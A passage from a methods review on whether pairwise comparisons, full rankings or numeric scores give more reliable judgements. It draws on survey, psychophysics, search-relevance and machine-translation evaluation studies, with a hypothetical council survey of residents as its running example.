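Jones and Inglis's 2023 reply addressed validity but not the psychological claim. They listed studies in which scores from comparisons correlated with marks, test results, teachers' estimates or earlier grades. These correlations are good evidence that the scores measure something relevant. But they could appear even if a comparison contained exactly as much error as a mark, so they can't show that people are better at comparing.

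*Validity objections to comparative judgement* (Jones, 2024) welcomed the critique as "needed and refreshing" and answered the psychological point with evidence from a single experiment. In that experiment, reported in *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (2015), Jones and Wheadon randomly divided 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 into two groups and showed them 24 written answers to a question about fractions. One group chose the better of two answers, while the other moved a slider from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better"). Neither group had marking criteria. The average reliability was 0.86 for the comparisons and −0.02 for the slider.

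Drift and leniency can't explain a reliability of zero. Suppose the quality of the answers varied with a standard deviation of 1, and each score contained the same two errors as in the council example. The scores of two pupils would then correlate at about 0.33, and the average scores of two groups of 25 at more than 0.9. So the pupils' scores must have contained almost no information about quality, either because the pupils couldn't turn their impressions into numbers or because they used the slider carelessly.

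Jones and Wheadon warned that their slider was only an experimental control and did not represent ordinary marking. Their experiment did show an advantage for comparisons, which critics had said nobody had shown, but only for untrained pupils using a bare scale. Benton and Gallacher's examiners had a detailed mark scheme and plenty of time, and the advantage disappeared once leniency was removed. A neighbourhood questionnaire that asks for a score from 0 to 10, without explaining what a 7 means, is closer to the pupils' slider than to the examiners' marking.

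## Why full rankings lose accuracy as lists grow

A full ranking shares the main advantages of a pairwise comparison. A resident who orders six projects on one page judges them all in the same mood and doesn't have to turn impressions into numbers. The ranking also gives the order of all 15 pairs. The usual reason for asking about pairs separately is that people rank less carefully as a list gets longer, especially towards the bottom.

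### Ranking as repeated choice

Statisticians often model a ranking as a series of choices. The resident picks the best of the six projects, crosses it off, picks the best of the remaining five, and continues until only one is left. At each step, the probability of picking project i is

P(i) = e^(wᵢ/σ) / (sum of e^(wⱼ/σ) over every project j still on the list)

With two projects left, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities at each step. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, and economists call it the rank-ordered logit. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, marketing researchers developed it independently and named it the "exploded" logit, because the model breaks one ranking into several choices.

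Anna and Ben had the same latent values: playground 8, garden 7, trees 6, library 5, bicycle lane 4 and shelters 2. If σ is 1, a resident with these values puts the playground first with probability 0.64. The probability of then picking the garden from the remaining five is also 0.64, and the next three choices follow the order of the values with probabilities 0.66, 0.71 and 0.88. The product of these five probabilities is 0.17, so only about one ranking in six matches the latent values exactly.

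Exact matches become rarer as a list grows because there are more chances to make a mistake, but the individual pairs need not become less accurate. In this model, the playground comes above the garden in 73% of rankings, however many other projects are on the list. This is also the Bradley–Terry probability for a direct question. If people ranked this way, each pair in a long ranking would be as accurate as a separate comparison. Any loss of accuracy on pairs must come from something the model leaves out, such as noise that increases with the length of the list.

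The effort of ranking certainly increases:

| Options | Possible orders | Pairs | Fewest comparisons that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 720 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 | 22 |

A person can find the best of ten options in nine comparisons by checking their current favourite against each remaining option. Finding second place the same way takes eight more, and ranking the whole list takes 45, one for every pair. Someone who remembered every earlier result and used it efficiently could finish in 22. People therefore have to repeat comparisons or rely on their memory of them, though a list they can see and rearrange makes this easier. MeasuringU's *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?* describes four or five items as easy to rank and ten or more as much more demanding.

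### Whether the lower ranks are noisier

Researchers usually estimate how strongly a feature such as price affects people's choices. If noise is the same at every step of a ranking, first choices and later choices should give the same estimates, apart from sampling error. Price will seem to matter less in the later choices if people make them more carelessly.

Chapman and Staelin (1982) found signs of this in marketing data. Using more ranks gave them more choices to analyse, but the lower ranks seemed less reliable, so they recommended keeping only the top few that passed a test of agreement with each other. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, analysed rankings of eight mobile phone options and found that the estimated effects shrank as they included more ranks. They proposed a version of the model that lets each rank have its own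 amount of noise.

Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) found unstable estimates even in rankings of four alternatives. Some estimates shrank, but some of the terms for an alternative's general appeal, apart from its listed features, grew. Extra noise alone would not explain this growth, and they considered the possibility that people decide differently at different ranks.

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, objected that perfectly coherent people can produce the same pattern. The rank-ordered logit assumes that errors follow the extreme value distribution. Under that distribution, knowing which option came first doesn't help predict the order of the rest. Most other distributions lack this property, including the normal distribution in Thurstone's model.

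In the main example, three options have latent values of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, with normally distributed errors. Each imaginary person forms one impression of each option and ranks the options by those impressions, so nobody takes less care over second place than over first. Option 1 comes first in 68.6% of rankings, option 2 in 24.7% and option 3 in 6.7%. From these first choices, the logit formula predicts that 79% of the people who put option 1 first will put option 2 second (24.7 / (24.7 + 6.7)). The true figure is 70%. An analyst who trusted the formula would wrongly conclude that people had become careless after their first choice.

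Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 samples of 500 such people. The standard test of consistency between ranks gave a false positive in 78% of the samples, compared with 5% when the errors followed the assumed curve. In another simulation, with five options, the apparent noise rose with each choice and by the fourth was about 1.6 times its original level.

Nair, Astroza and colleagues (2017) point out a related weakness in *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach*. The logit formula gives the same ranking a different probability if people work from the bottom up. Suppose e^(w/σ) is 4 for the playground, 2 for the garden and 1 for the trees. If residents pick the best project first, the order garden, playground, trees has a probability of 2/7 × 4/5, or 23%. If they discard the worst first, the formula uses the reciprocals of these values, and the probability is 4/7 × 1/3, or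 19%. A resident who eliminates bad projects first may therefore look inconsistent to an analyst who assumes residents pick the best first.

Analysts can't tell whether real people rank the bottom of a list as carefully as the top by fitting this model to one ranking per person. A better method is to have the same people rank the same list twice. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) did this in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, with 101 people and ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power. The second ranking came only minutes after the first, so people's values had little time to change.

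The two rankings agreed only moderately. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exact opposites, averaged 0.47. Some participants saw the values described in different words the second time. Among those who saw the same words both times, tau averaged 0.55, which means about 35 of the 45 pairs kept their order and 10 were reversed.

The rankings were least stable in the middle. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for tenth, so the bottom was only slightly less stable than the top. This pattern can be explained without fatigue. A value in the middle can move up or down, whereas the top one can only move down. People may also care about the middle values almost equally, and because a ranking doesn't allow ties, they have to put those values in an order that may change the next time.

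Liang and colleagues got a higher tau, 0.69, by repeatedly asking other participants to pick the best and worst of five or six values, but those sessions averaged 8.6 minutes instead of 4.6. The effort of ranking may also affect some people more than others. In *Empirical Investigation of Ranking vs Best–Worst Scaling Generated Preferences* (2020), older people were less consistent when they ranked than when they answered best–worst questions, while younger people were about equally consistent in both.

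### Rankings that ignore the options

Some rankings don't reflect any opinion. On a ballot laid out as a grid, with candidates in rows and ranks in columns, a voter can fill in a diagonal line. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, calls this "pattern ranking" and looked for it in a survey of 354 Alaskans before the 2022 elections. Respondents ranked the four candidates in each of two races, then ranked them again with the names in a new random order. In the two races, 31% and 37% of respondents marked the same pattern both times, although no more than 3% had seen the names in the same order. Someone with firm preferences would usually have marked a different pattern the second time.

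Atsusaka and Kim (2025) developed a way to estimate how many answers to a ranking question are random, meaning unrelated to what the person thinks. They used a YouGov survey in which 1,082 American adults ranked four parts of their identity (political party, race, gender and religion) by importance. Each person saw the four items in random order. The survey also included an "anchor question", a ranking task with a known answer. It asked people to order a household, a neighbourhood, a city or town, and a state from smallest to largest.

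Of the 1,082 people, 754 (69.7%) gave the right order. Some of them must have been lucky, since a random answer is right one time in 24. If r is the share of random answers and everyone else answers correctly, then

share correct = (1 − r) + r/24

so r = (1 − 0.697) × 24/23, or 31.6%. Atsusaka and Kim then assumed that the same share of people had answered the identity question at random.

Randomising the order of items solves only part of this problem. Suppose the council always prints the bus shelters first and 30% of residents copy the printed order. The shelters then get first places from that 30%, who have expressed no opinion. If the council shuffles the list for each resident, the copied rankings are spread evenly over all possible orders and no longer favour any project, but they still make residents look more indifferent than they are.

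For the identity question, a random answer gives every item an average rank of 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. Random answers therefore pull all the averages towards 2.5. To undo this, Atsusaka and Kim subtract the random part and rescale the rest:

corrected result = (observed result − r × result from random answers) / (1 − r)

An observed average rank of 3, for example, becomes (3 − 0.316 × 2.5) / 0.684, or 3.23. Party had the lowest average importance and gender the highest, and the correction made the gap between them 1.55 times as large. In the raw data, people seemed to put party first about as often as race, but after the correction they rarely put party first.

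The estimate of 31.6% depends on the anchor question. Someone who ranked the places carefully but mistakenly went from largest to smallest would count as a random responder. Atsusaka and Kim acknowledge that a strict definition of a correct answer tends to make the estimate too high. They recommend erring on the low side so that the correction doesn't exaggerate the differences between items.

If nobody ranks by position, each of the 24 ways to rearrange the on-screen order of a shuffled list should make up about 4.2% of answers. In the identity question, 8.8% of people kept the on-screen order and 6.7% reversed it exactly. About 20% of those who got the anchor question wrong did one or the other, while those who got it right showed no clear sign of ranking by position. This supports the view that the anchor question identifies inattentive people, but copying or reversing the order accounts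 for only a small part of the 31.6%.

Deleting everyone who fails an attention check would be less reliable than Atsusaka and Kim's correction, because people's attention varies during a survey. The results of two attention checks in the same survey had a correlation of only 0.25. The correction needs only the overall share of random answers to be the same for the two questions, even if different people give them.

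The correction also doesn't show how the random responders would have answered if they had paid attention. The uncorrected results already describe the whole population correctly if these people have no preferences among the items, while the corrected results do so if they hold the same range of views as everyone else. Researchers can't tell which case applies without more information about who answers at random and why.

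Random answers do less harm when a council only wants to know which project is ahead, as long as it shuffles the list. If 60% of attentive residents prefer the playground to the garden and 30% of all residents answer at random, the playground's share falls to 57%. The playground still wins, but the council would need about twice as many residents to be equally sure of the result.

The 31.6% figure comes from a list of only four items, so it can't show that longer lists are worse. It also isn't evidence against ranking in particular, because people can click at random when choosing between two options too. Atsusaka and Kim cite research on conjoint experiments, in which people typically choose between two described profiles. An estimated 19% to 27% of people in those experiments answered differently when the same question was repeated. A random choice between two options matches an earlier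 answer half the time, so the share of careless answers may well have been higher.

People seem to take more care with real ballots. Alaska lists candidates alphabetically in its first state house district and shifts the order by one place in each of the 39 that follow. Atsusaka used this rotation to check whether a ranking was more common where it matched the printed order. In the 2022 Senate election, matching rankings were more common by between 0.6 and about 3 percentage points, depending on the ranking. These figures cover only voters who ranked all four candidates. They measure copying accurately only if voters in different districts otherwise had similar preferences, and they leave out voters who followed any pattern other than the printed order.

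Mistakes in filling in the ballot are a separate problem. Pettigrew and Radley (2023) found that about 4.7% of voters made at least one marking error on a ranked ballot. Cormack (2024) found that one such error, ranking the same candidate more than once, was more common in areas with lower incomes and less education. A voter who makes a marking error may still have clear preferences, so the 4.7% is not comparable with the 31.6% in the survey.

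### Rankings against pairs

Comparing error rates per question is likely to be unfair to rankings, because one ranking of six projects orders 15 pairs and a pairwise question orders only one. A ranking with two neighbouring projects swapped is wrong as a whole but still orders 14 of the 15 pairs correctly. But errors in the 15 pairs are not independent. If a resident accidentally drags the worst project to the top, five pairs become wrong at once, whereas a slip in a pairwise question affects only one.

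Consistency checks, by contrast, unfairly favor rankings over pairwise comparisons. A resident answering separate questions can prefer the playground to the garden, the garden to the trees, and the trees to the playground. A ranking can't record such a cycle, so it always looks consistent, even if the resident had to put conflicting preferences in order.

Early psychologists who compared rankings with paired comparisons mostly favoured rankings. Barrett, in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, tried both on weights, handwriting samples and statements that people believed to different degrees. *Some Characteristics of Judgments of Evaluation* credits Barrett with showing that ranking was simpler, quicker and more reliable. Hevner's *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* tested both methods on handwriting again, with 370 people ranking 20 specimens.

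Thurstone, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, reported that Hevner's rankings and pairwise comparisons of 20 specimens gave "practically identical" results, and recommended ranking to avoid asking about all 190 pairs. The participants could look at the specimens as often as they liked and revise their order, which must have reduced how much they had to remember. But the agreement was between scales that combined many people's answers, so it doesn't show that each person ranked the specimens as accurately as they would have judged the pairs.

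*How Many Alternatives Can Be Ranked?* (2016) describes a more direct test, in which the same 300 people answered 15 pairwise questions about states of health and ranked six short lists, two each of three, four and five states. The researchers broke the rankings down into pairs and found that 82.8% matched the direct answers. That is good agreement, since people's answers also vary when the format stays the same. If each format independently brought out a person's usual preference 90% of the time, the two would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²).

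Rankings agreed more closely with pairwise answers when the lists were longer. A statistical model predicted the probability of each choice, once from the rankings and once from the pairwise answers. The two sets of predictions correlated at 0.79 for lists of three, 0.85 for lists of four and 0.89 for lists of five. This contradicts the idea that every added item makes a ranking worse, but part of the improvement probably comes from the amount of data. Two rankings of three states give six pair relations per person, and two rankings of five give 20. Even if people ranked the longer lists a little less carefully, the extra relations could outweigh that. The experiment also used lists of no more than five, while Liang and colleagues found so many changes in lists of ten.

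Ranking is clearly faster than asking about every pair. Liang and colleagues' participants ranked ten values twice in an average session of 4.6 minutes, so each ranking took at most 2.3 minutes on average. Separate questions about all 45 pairs would have to take about three seconds each to match that. A council comparing six projects therefore has little reason to replace a shuffled ranking with all 15 pairwise questions, unless it wants to detect cycles. With ten or more projects, it should trust the order of the middle places less, and asking about selected pairs becomes more attractive.

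## Experiments that put comparisons and scores to the same test

A resident who gives the playground 8 and the street trees 6 has also told the council which of the two they prefer, so it is puzzling that a direct comparison could ever be more accurate than a pair of scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes this puzzle using the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about what the data measure. Turning scores into an order discards information, so the order should never be more informative than the scores.

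The theorem is correct, but it applies to direct comparisons only if people make them by scoring both items in their heads, with the usual errors, and picking the higher score. Researchers can test that assumption by asking some people to compare items and others to score them, converting the scores into choices, and counting the errors in both sets. If the direct choices contain fewer errors, people can't be deriving them from the same error-prone scores.

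### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran this test in the seven experiments of their 2015 paper. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment to compare or to score. Participants judged how much of a box a circle filled, how old people in photographs were, how far apart American cities were, how many spelling mistakes a paragraph contained and how high a piano note was. They also judged taglines for a product and the results of an image search for "Internet". The times in the table are medians for the whole task.

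| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

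For taglines and search results, which had no correct answer, "errors" means disagreements between participants. Comparisons did better in six of the seven tasks, but several of the gaps are small.

Part of the difference comes from ties. A person who scores can give two circles the same number, while a person who compares has to pick one. Shah and colleagues counted a tie as half an error, as if the person had tossed a coin. Their table doesn't separate ties from mistakes, but the standard deviations they report allow an estimate. If f is the share of pairs in the wrong order and t is the share of ties, then

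average error = f + t/2

average squared error = f + t/4

so t is four times the difference between the two averages. For circles, the average error is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.31, which makes the average squared error 0.17² + 0.31², or 0.125. That gives t = 4 × (0.17 − 0.125), or about 18%, and leaves only about 8% of pairs in the wrong order. People who compared circles directly got 6% wrong. Most of the 11-point gap therefore consists of pairs that people scored equally, probably because they rounded their estimates.

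The same calculation for city distances gives about 6% ties and 17% outright mistakes, which matches the error rate for direct comparisons. For ages there were almost no ties, so the difference there, if it is real, comes from mistakes. A tie is a problem if the council needs one person to say which of two projects is better. It does less harm when many people's scores are added up, because different people will tie different pairs.

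*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed six of the seven tasks, leaving out the circles. The data were 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 choices converted from scores. For each pair of items, the test checks whether people favoured the same item equally often in both formats. It then shuffles the answers between the formats many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. For the six tasks together, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003).

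When each task was tested separately, only the ages gave a clear result (p = 0.001). The p-values for taglines and search results were 0.08 and 0.19, and those for spelling, distances and piano notes were all above 0.5. The test detects any difference between the two sets of choices, so it can't show which format had fewer errors. But the result for ages suggests that people don't always compare items by scoring each one first.

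Given the number of answers in each task, the standard error of the gap in error rates would be about 3 percentage points for ages and distances, 4 for piano notes and 5 for spelling, even if every answer were independent. Among the tasks with a correct answer, only circles and piano notes have gaps more than twice their likely sampling error.

The comparison tasks were shorter mainly because they contained half as many questions. People making comparisons answered one question for every two items, so ten photographs required five comparisons or ten scores. A choice between two faces took about 6 seconds and an age estimate about 7. For spelling, a comparison took 79 seconds and a count 66, and for taglines a comparison took 50 seconds and a score 34. Five comparisons also settle only five of the 45 possible pairs of photographs, whereas ten scores put all 45 in some order.

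Shah and colleagues then looked at how well small groups did on the three tasks that allowed this analysis. They drew five people at random from each format, used a statistical model to estimate the value of every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. In the table, a lower squared error and a higher Kendall's tau are better.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Tau, comparisons | Tau, scores |
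|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons look much better here, especially for distances, but the distance result is hard to reconcile with the first table. A single person's scores put 80% of the distance pairs in the right order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). Five people together should do at least as well, yet their tau was 0.09. One possible reason is that the model of scores doesn't adjust for leniency or spread, so one person who guesses very large numbers can outweigh the other four. Another is that the data changed. The 2014 draft gave an error rate of 46% for scored distances, which would fit a tau of 0.08, while the 2015 paper gives 20%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the distance result is weak evidence.

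### Small differences between images

People who design image software often need to know whether viewers can see a slight loss of quality. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk tested four ways of asking in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (2012). They took ten photographs and made six altered versions of each, three with increasing compression and three with increasing sharpening. In the simplest method, viewers saw one image for three seconds and rated it as excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. In the second, they saw the original and an altered version in turn and rated both. In the third, they saw two versions side by side and had to choose the better one. In the fourth, they also marked on a sliding scale how much better it was.

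Seventeen people took part in the rating experiments and 11 in the pairwise ones, and everyone repeated each experiment three times on different days. Mantiuk and colleagues measured sensitivity by effect size, the difference between the average scores of two versions divided by the standard deviation of those scores. A method with less random error gives a larger effect size for the same two versions.

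Forced choice had the largest effect size, and its advantage over both rating methods was statistically significant. A researcher would need 29 forced-choice measurements or 66 single-image ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference between medium and strong compression. For light and medium compression, the numbers were 26 and 38. All four methods put the versions in almost the same order, so the benefit of forced choice was that it needed fewer answers.

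Asking viewers how much better one image was than the other did not help. The effect size for this method fell between those of forced choice and the ratings, without differing significantly from either, and each answer took longer. Showing viewers the original image before they rated an altered one did not significantly improve the results either.

Forced choice was also quick. The next table shows how many times a viewer could judge a full set of versions of one photograph in 30 minutes. The figures are set so that 80% of viewers would manage at least that many.

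| Versions in the set | Rating one image | Rating with the original | Forced choice | Choice plus size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 40 | 170 | 130 |
| 5 | 37 | 20 | 80 | 52 |
| 8 | 26 | 13 | 44 | 27 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 31 | 18 |

These times depend on a sorting procedure that used earlier answers to decide which pair to show next and skipped the rest. Without it, the time for forced choice would rise steeply with the number of versions. The rating times also included a fixed three-second display, whereas viewers could choose between two images as fast as they liked.

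The experiment's scoring may have slightly favoured forced choice. Mantiuk and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the altered image from their rating of the original, so errors in rating the original also affected the result. They also chose small but noticeable differences, and warned that single-image ratings might do better where the differences are larger. Viewers will rarely put an obviously excellent image and an obviously bad one in the wrong order on any scale.

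### Search results

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) compared the formats on a task that requires reading. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages worked through 51 search queries, each with about 12 pages from three search engines. For some queries they graded each page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect". For others they chose the better of two pages, and for the rest they made the same choice but could also say that they "definitely" preferred one. Two people judged each query in each format, so Carterette and colleagues could measure how often the two agreed.

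When one person preferred one page to another, the second person agreed about 76% of the time. When Carterette and colleagues instead derived preferences from grades, breaking ties at random, agreement was only about 66%. The grades also varied between people. When one person graded a page "Good", the second gave it the same grade 29% of the time.

The size of the advantage again depends on ties. Breaking them with a coin toss assumes that two people forced to choose between equally graded pages would agree half the time. Carterette and colleagues tried other assumptions and found that direct choices kept a significant lead if agreement on these pairs was about 70% or lower. Above 80%, the grades did better. Such high agreement is unlikely, because people agreed on only about three-quarters of all direct choices, and pages with the same grade are presumably harder than average to tell apart.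 The advantage of comparisons therefore seems real, though it may well be smaller than ten percentage points.

The "definitely" option was as unhelpful as the sliding scale for images. When one person definitely preferred a page, the other also definitely preferred it only 13% to 25% of the time. When the two strengths of preference were treated as the same answer, agreement was slightly lower than with the plain choice.

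People took a median of 2.9 seconds to choose between two pages and 6.3 seconds to grade one. The preferred page stayed on screen for the next comparison, so people usually had only one new page to read, or none. Even when a page was new to them, the choice took only 3.9 seconds. But comparing all 66 pairs of 12 pages would take more than three minutes, while grading the 12 pages would take about 76 seconds.

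### Arguments, job performance and first impressions

Comparisons can also be quite inaccurate. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written arguments from teams that had tried to solve logic puzzles, estimation problems and other questions with known answers. They showed people two arguments about the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. If good reasoning tends to lead to correct answers, people should usually pick the argument that supports the more accurate answer.

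The 218 online participants did so 62% of the time, and six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning did so 74% of the time. The experts judged only nine of the 17 problems. On those nine, with equal numbers of judgements per pair, the online participants did so 66% of the time and the experts 76%. Two online participants agreed on 71% of pairs, and two experts on 81%. Most choices were quick because people had usually read the arguments in earlier pairs. The median time was 9 seconds for online participants and 14 seconds for experts.

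These averages cover problems with very different results. Online participants chose the argument for the more accurate answer 98% of the time on one visual puzzle, but only 36% of the time on one reasoning problem, which is below the 50% expected by chance. On a probability problem that few teams had solved, even the experts chose it only 44% of the time. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since a sound argument can end in a wrong answer.

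Marcoci and colleagues conclude that forced choice avoids the variability of rating scales, but nobody in their experiments scored the arguments. Their results show that people can compare arguments better than chance, but not that they would have done worse with scores.

In research on people's job performance, attitudes and traits, "comparative" usually has a weaker meaning. Goffin and Olson's review *Is It All Relative?* covers comparative ratings, in which a person still gives a number, but relative to other people, such as an employee's colleagues. The review found that such ratings were generally more valid than ratings on a scale that mentions nobody else. This supports giving people a point of reference, which a council could do while still using scores. For example, a questionnaire could ask residents to rate each project against a typical park bench scheme they all know.

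Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019), in *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, asked people how they arrived at such ratings. People said that for a relative rating, they first evaluated their own performance and then compared it with the group's. This is close to the process that Shah and colleagues thought their results ruled out. The evidence is weak because it comes from a conference poster and people may not know how they reach a judgement, but it suggests that the process may differ from task to task.

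Best–worst questions also avoid numbers. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* reports that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found them more reliable than ratings for judgements about language, both in the results for a whole group and in the same person's answers at different times. The result for individuals is valuable because most of the experiments above measured agreement between people, which mixes error with differences of opinion.

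### Where scores do as well

The best evidence for ratings comes from asking the same people in both formats. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022), 145 people rated how much they liked each of 20 abstract paintings from −10 to 10, chose between the paintings in all 190 possible pairs, and then rated them all again. In a second experiment, 197 people did the same with photographs of 20 faces, except that only about half of the participants rated the faces before comparing them.

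For the paintings, Kattner and Gast fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The resulting values accounted for 89% of the variation in the average first ratings and 97% in the average second ratings. For the faces, where the model also had to allow for gender, the figures were 93% and 98%. Twenty ratings per person gave almost the same scale as 190 comparisons.

Kattner and Gast warn against taking the ratings at face value because they rose with the logarithm of the values from the choices. But they write the Bradley–Terry model as

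P(a over b) = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

where u is e raised to the power of the latent value w (with σ set to 1). The logarithm of u is therefore w itself. On the scale of latent values that statisticians normally use with the model, the ratings of the paintings rose in nearly a straight line.

These correlations are between averages over about 100 people or more. Averaging removes most random error, so the correlations reveal little about how much error one person's rating contains. *Why rate when you could compare?*, which makes a case for comparisons, also describes average ratings as repeatable when raters agree and there are enough of them. Practice may also partly explain the close match after the comparisons, since by then people had seen every painting many times.

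Average ratings from before and after the comparisons correlated at 0.92 for paintings and 0.97 for faces, so the order hardly changed. But ratings rose overall, with the average painting going from −0.3 to 0.6, perhaps because people grew fonder of images they kept seeing. Comparisons alone could not have detected this rise.

The five experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, by contrast, agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. The two findings are compatible, because averaging over five people removes much less error than averaging over 145. A council that can reach hundreds of residents is closer to Kattner and Gast's situation, while a jury of five is closer to that of the experts.

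### Why translation researchers went back to scores

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have tried both comparisons and scores in large experiments. In a yearly contest at a conference called WMT, human judges decide which translation system is best. In 2006 and 2007, the judges scored translations for fluency and for how much of the meaning survived. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes how vague these scales were. A 3 meant "much meaning" on the meaning scale and "non-native English" on the fluency scale.

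The contest adopted ranking as its official method in 2008. According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), ranking took less effort than the early scoring, and judges agreed with each other more often. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that individual judges also gave more consistent answers. But in 2017 the organisers replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which a judge sees one translation at a time and moves a slider from 0 to 100.

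The main reason for the change to scores, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The organisers needed a reliable order of many systems, and they could get it by averaging many scores, even if a single score was no more accurate than a single comparison. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* reports that this requires 15 or more judgements per item. The change seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly at the time, since *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites a correlation above 0.9 between the results of the two methods.

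Direct assessment worked less well as the systems improved. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* describes cases where direct assessment wrongly ranked good human translations below machine output. A correlation above 0.9 across a wide range of systems can hide such mistakes, because it depends mostly on telling good systems from bad ones. The contest's organizers have since tried asking judges to mark individual errors and have added clearer descriptions to the points on the scale. *Error Span Annotation* reports that the clearer descriptions raised agreement between judges.

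Some researchers returned to ranking to test whether machines had really caught up with human translators. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) used it because evaluators, who read the sentences in their original order and in context, could then see all three translations of a sentence together. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* describes pairwise evaluation as simpler and more intuitive. These advantages favour comparison when there are two or three systems to judge, but in a contest with 20, the number of pairs can outweigh them.

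### Which tasks show a clear gain

The clearest gains from comparisons are in tasks where people can perceive a difference but have no familiar way to put a number on it. Examples include piano notes, slightly damaged images, the relevance of web pages, and the answers about fractions that untrained pupils judged with a bare slider. Circle areas are another example, although most of that gain came from avoiding ties. The gains matter most when only a few people judge each item.

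The evidence is weak or absent for counting spelling mistakes, estimating distances and judging taglines. When people estimated ages, comparisons and scores produced different choices, but the difference in error rates was too small to be sure of. When people judged how much they liked paintings and faces, there was no clear gain once researchers averaged the ratings of a hundred people.

A resident's opinion of a playground is probably closer to liking a painting than to hearing a piano note. If several hundred residents each score all six projects in a random order, the average scores should rank the projects in nearly the same order as comparisons would. The council would have a stronger reason to use comparisons if it asked a panel of five to choose between similar playground designs.

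## When pairwise answers are inconsistent or misleading

People contradict themselves even when they only have to say which of two options is better. How much this matters depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random error varies from one answer to the next and can favour either option. Systematic error pushes answers in the same direction every time, as the playground's bright watercolour did in the earlier example.

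Repeating a question reduces only random error. Suppose a resident picks the project they prefer 70% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. The majority of five answers will then be right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 answers 98% of the time. But if a misleading question lowers the chance of a right answer to 45%, the majority of five will be right only 41% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 31%. Asking 25 residents who share the same bias would have the same effect, and the council would become more confident in the wrong project as it collected more answers.

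### How often people repeat their answers

*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) measures random error in surveys that ask people to choose between two profiles, each a list of features. These questions can be demanding. In an example from a talk with the same title (King, 2024), people read 13 facts about each of two candidates for the US House of Representatives, then choose between them.

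Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published experiments with 3,289 Americans. People answered five questions and then a sixth that repeated the first with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, they gave the same answer 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Memory probably did little to raise this figure, because none of the 9,472 people in the whole project reported noticing a repeated question.

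This doesn't mean that 23% of answers were wrong, because two answers disagree when either one of them is wrong. If each answer has an independent probability q of being the opposite of what the person prefers, then

agreement = (1 − q)² + q²

and an agreement of 77% gives a q of about 13%. The formula assumes that everyone has a definite preference. It also can't detect a mistake that someone makes both times.

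In another survey, Clayton and colleagues repeated the questions after about a week. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when choosing between profiles, and 86.7% to 97.4% of the time on ordinary questions about parties and policies. The delay did not make agreement unusually low, so most of the inconsistency probably arises while people answer, not because they change their minds.

Random error pulls comparison results towards 50%, which can mislead a council that compares groups. Suppose 70% of younger residents and 65% of older residents prefer the playground to the garden. If 20% of the younger residents' answers and 5% of the older residents' answers are the reverse of what they prefer, the council will see 62% and 63.5% and conclude that older residents are keener on the playground. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger people. When the researchers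 corrected for this error in the eight experiments, about 5% of the differences between groups changed direction.

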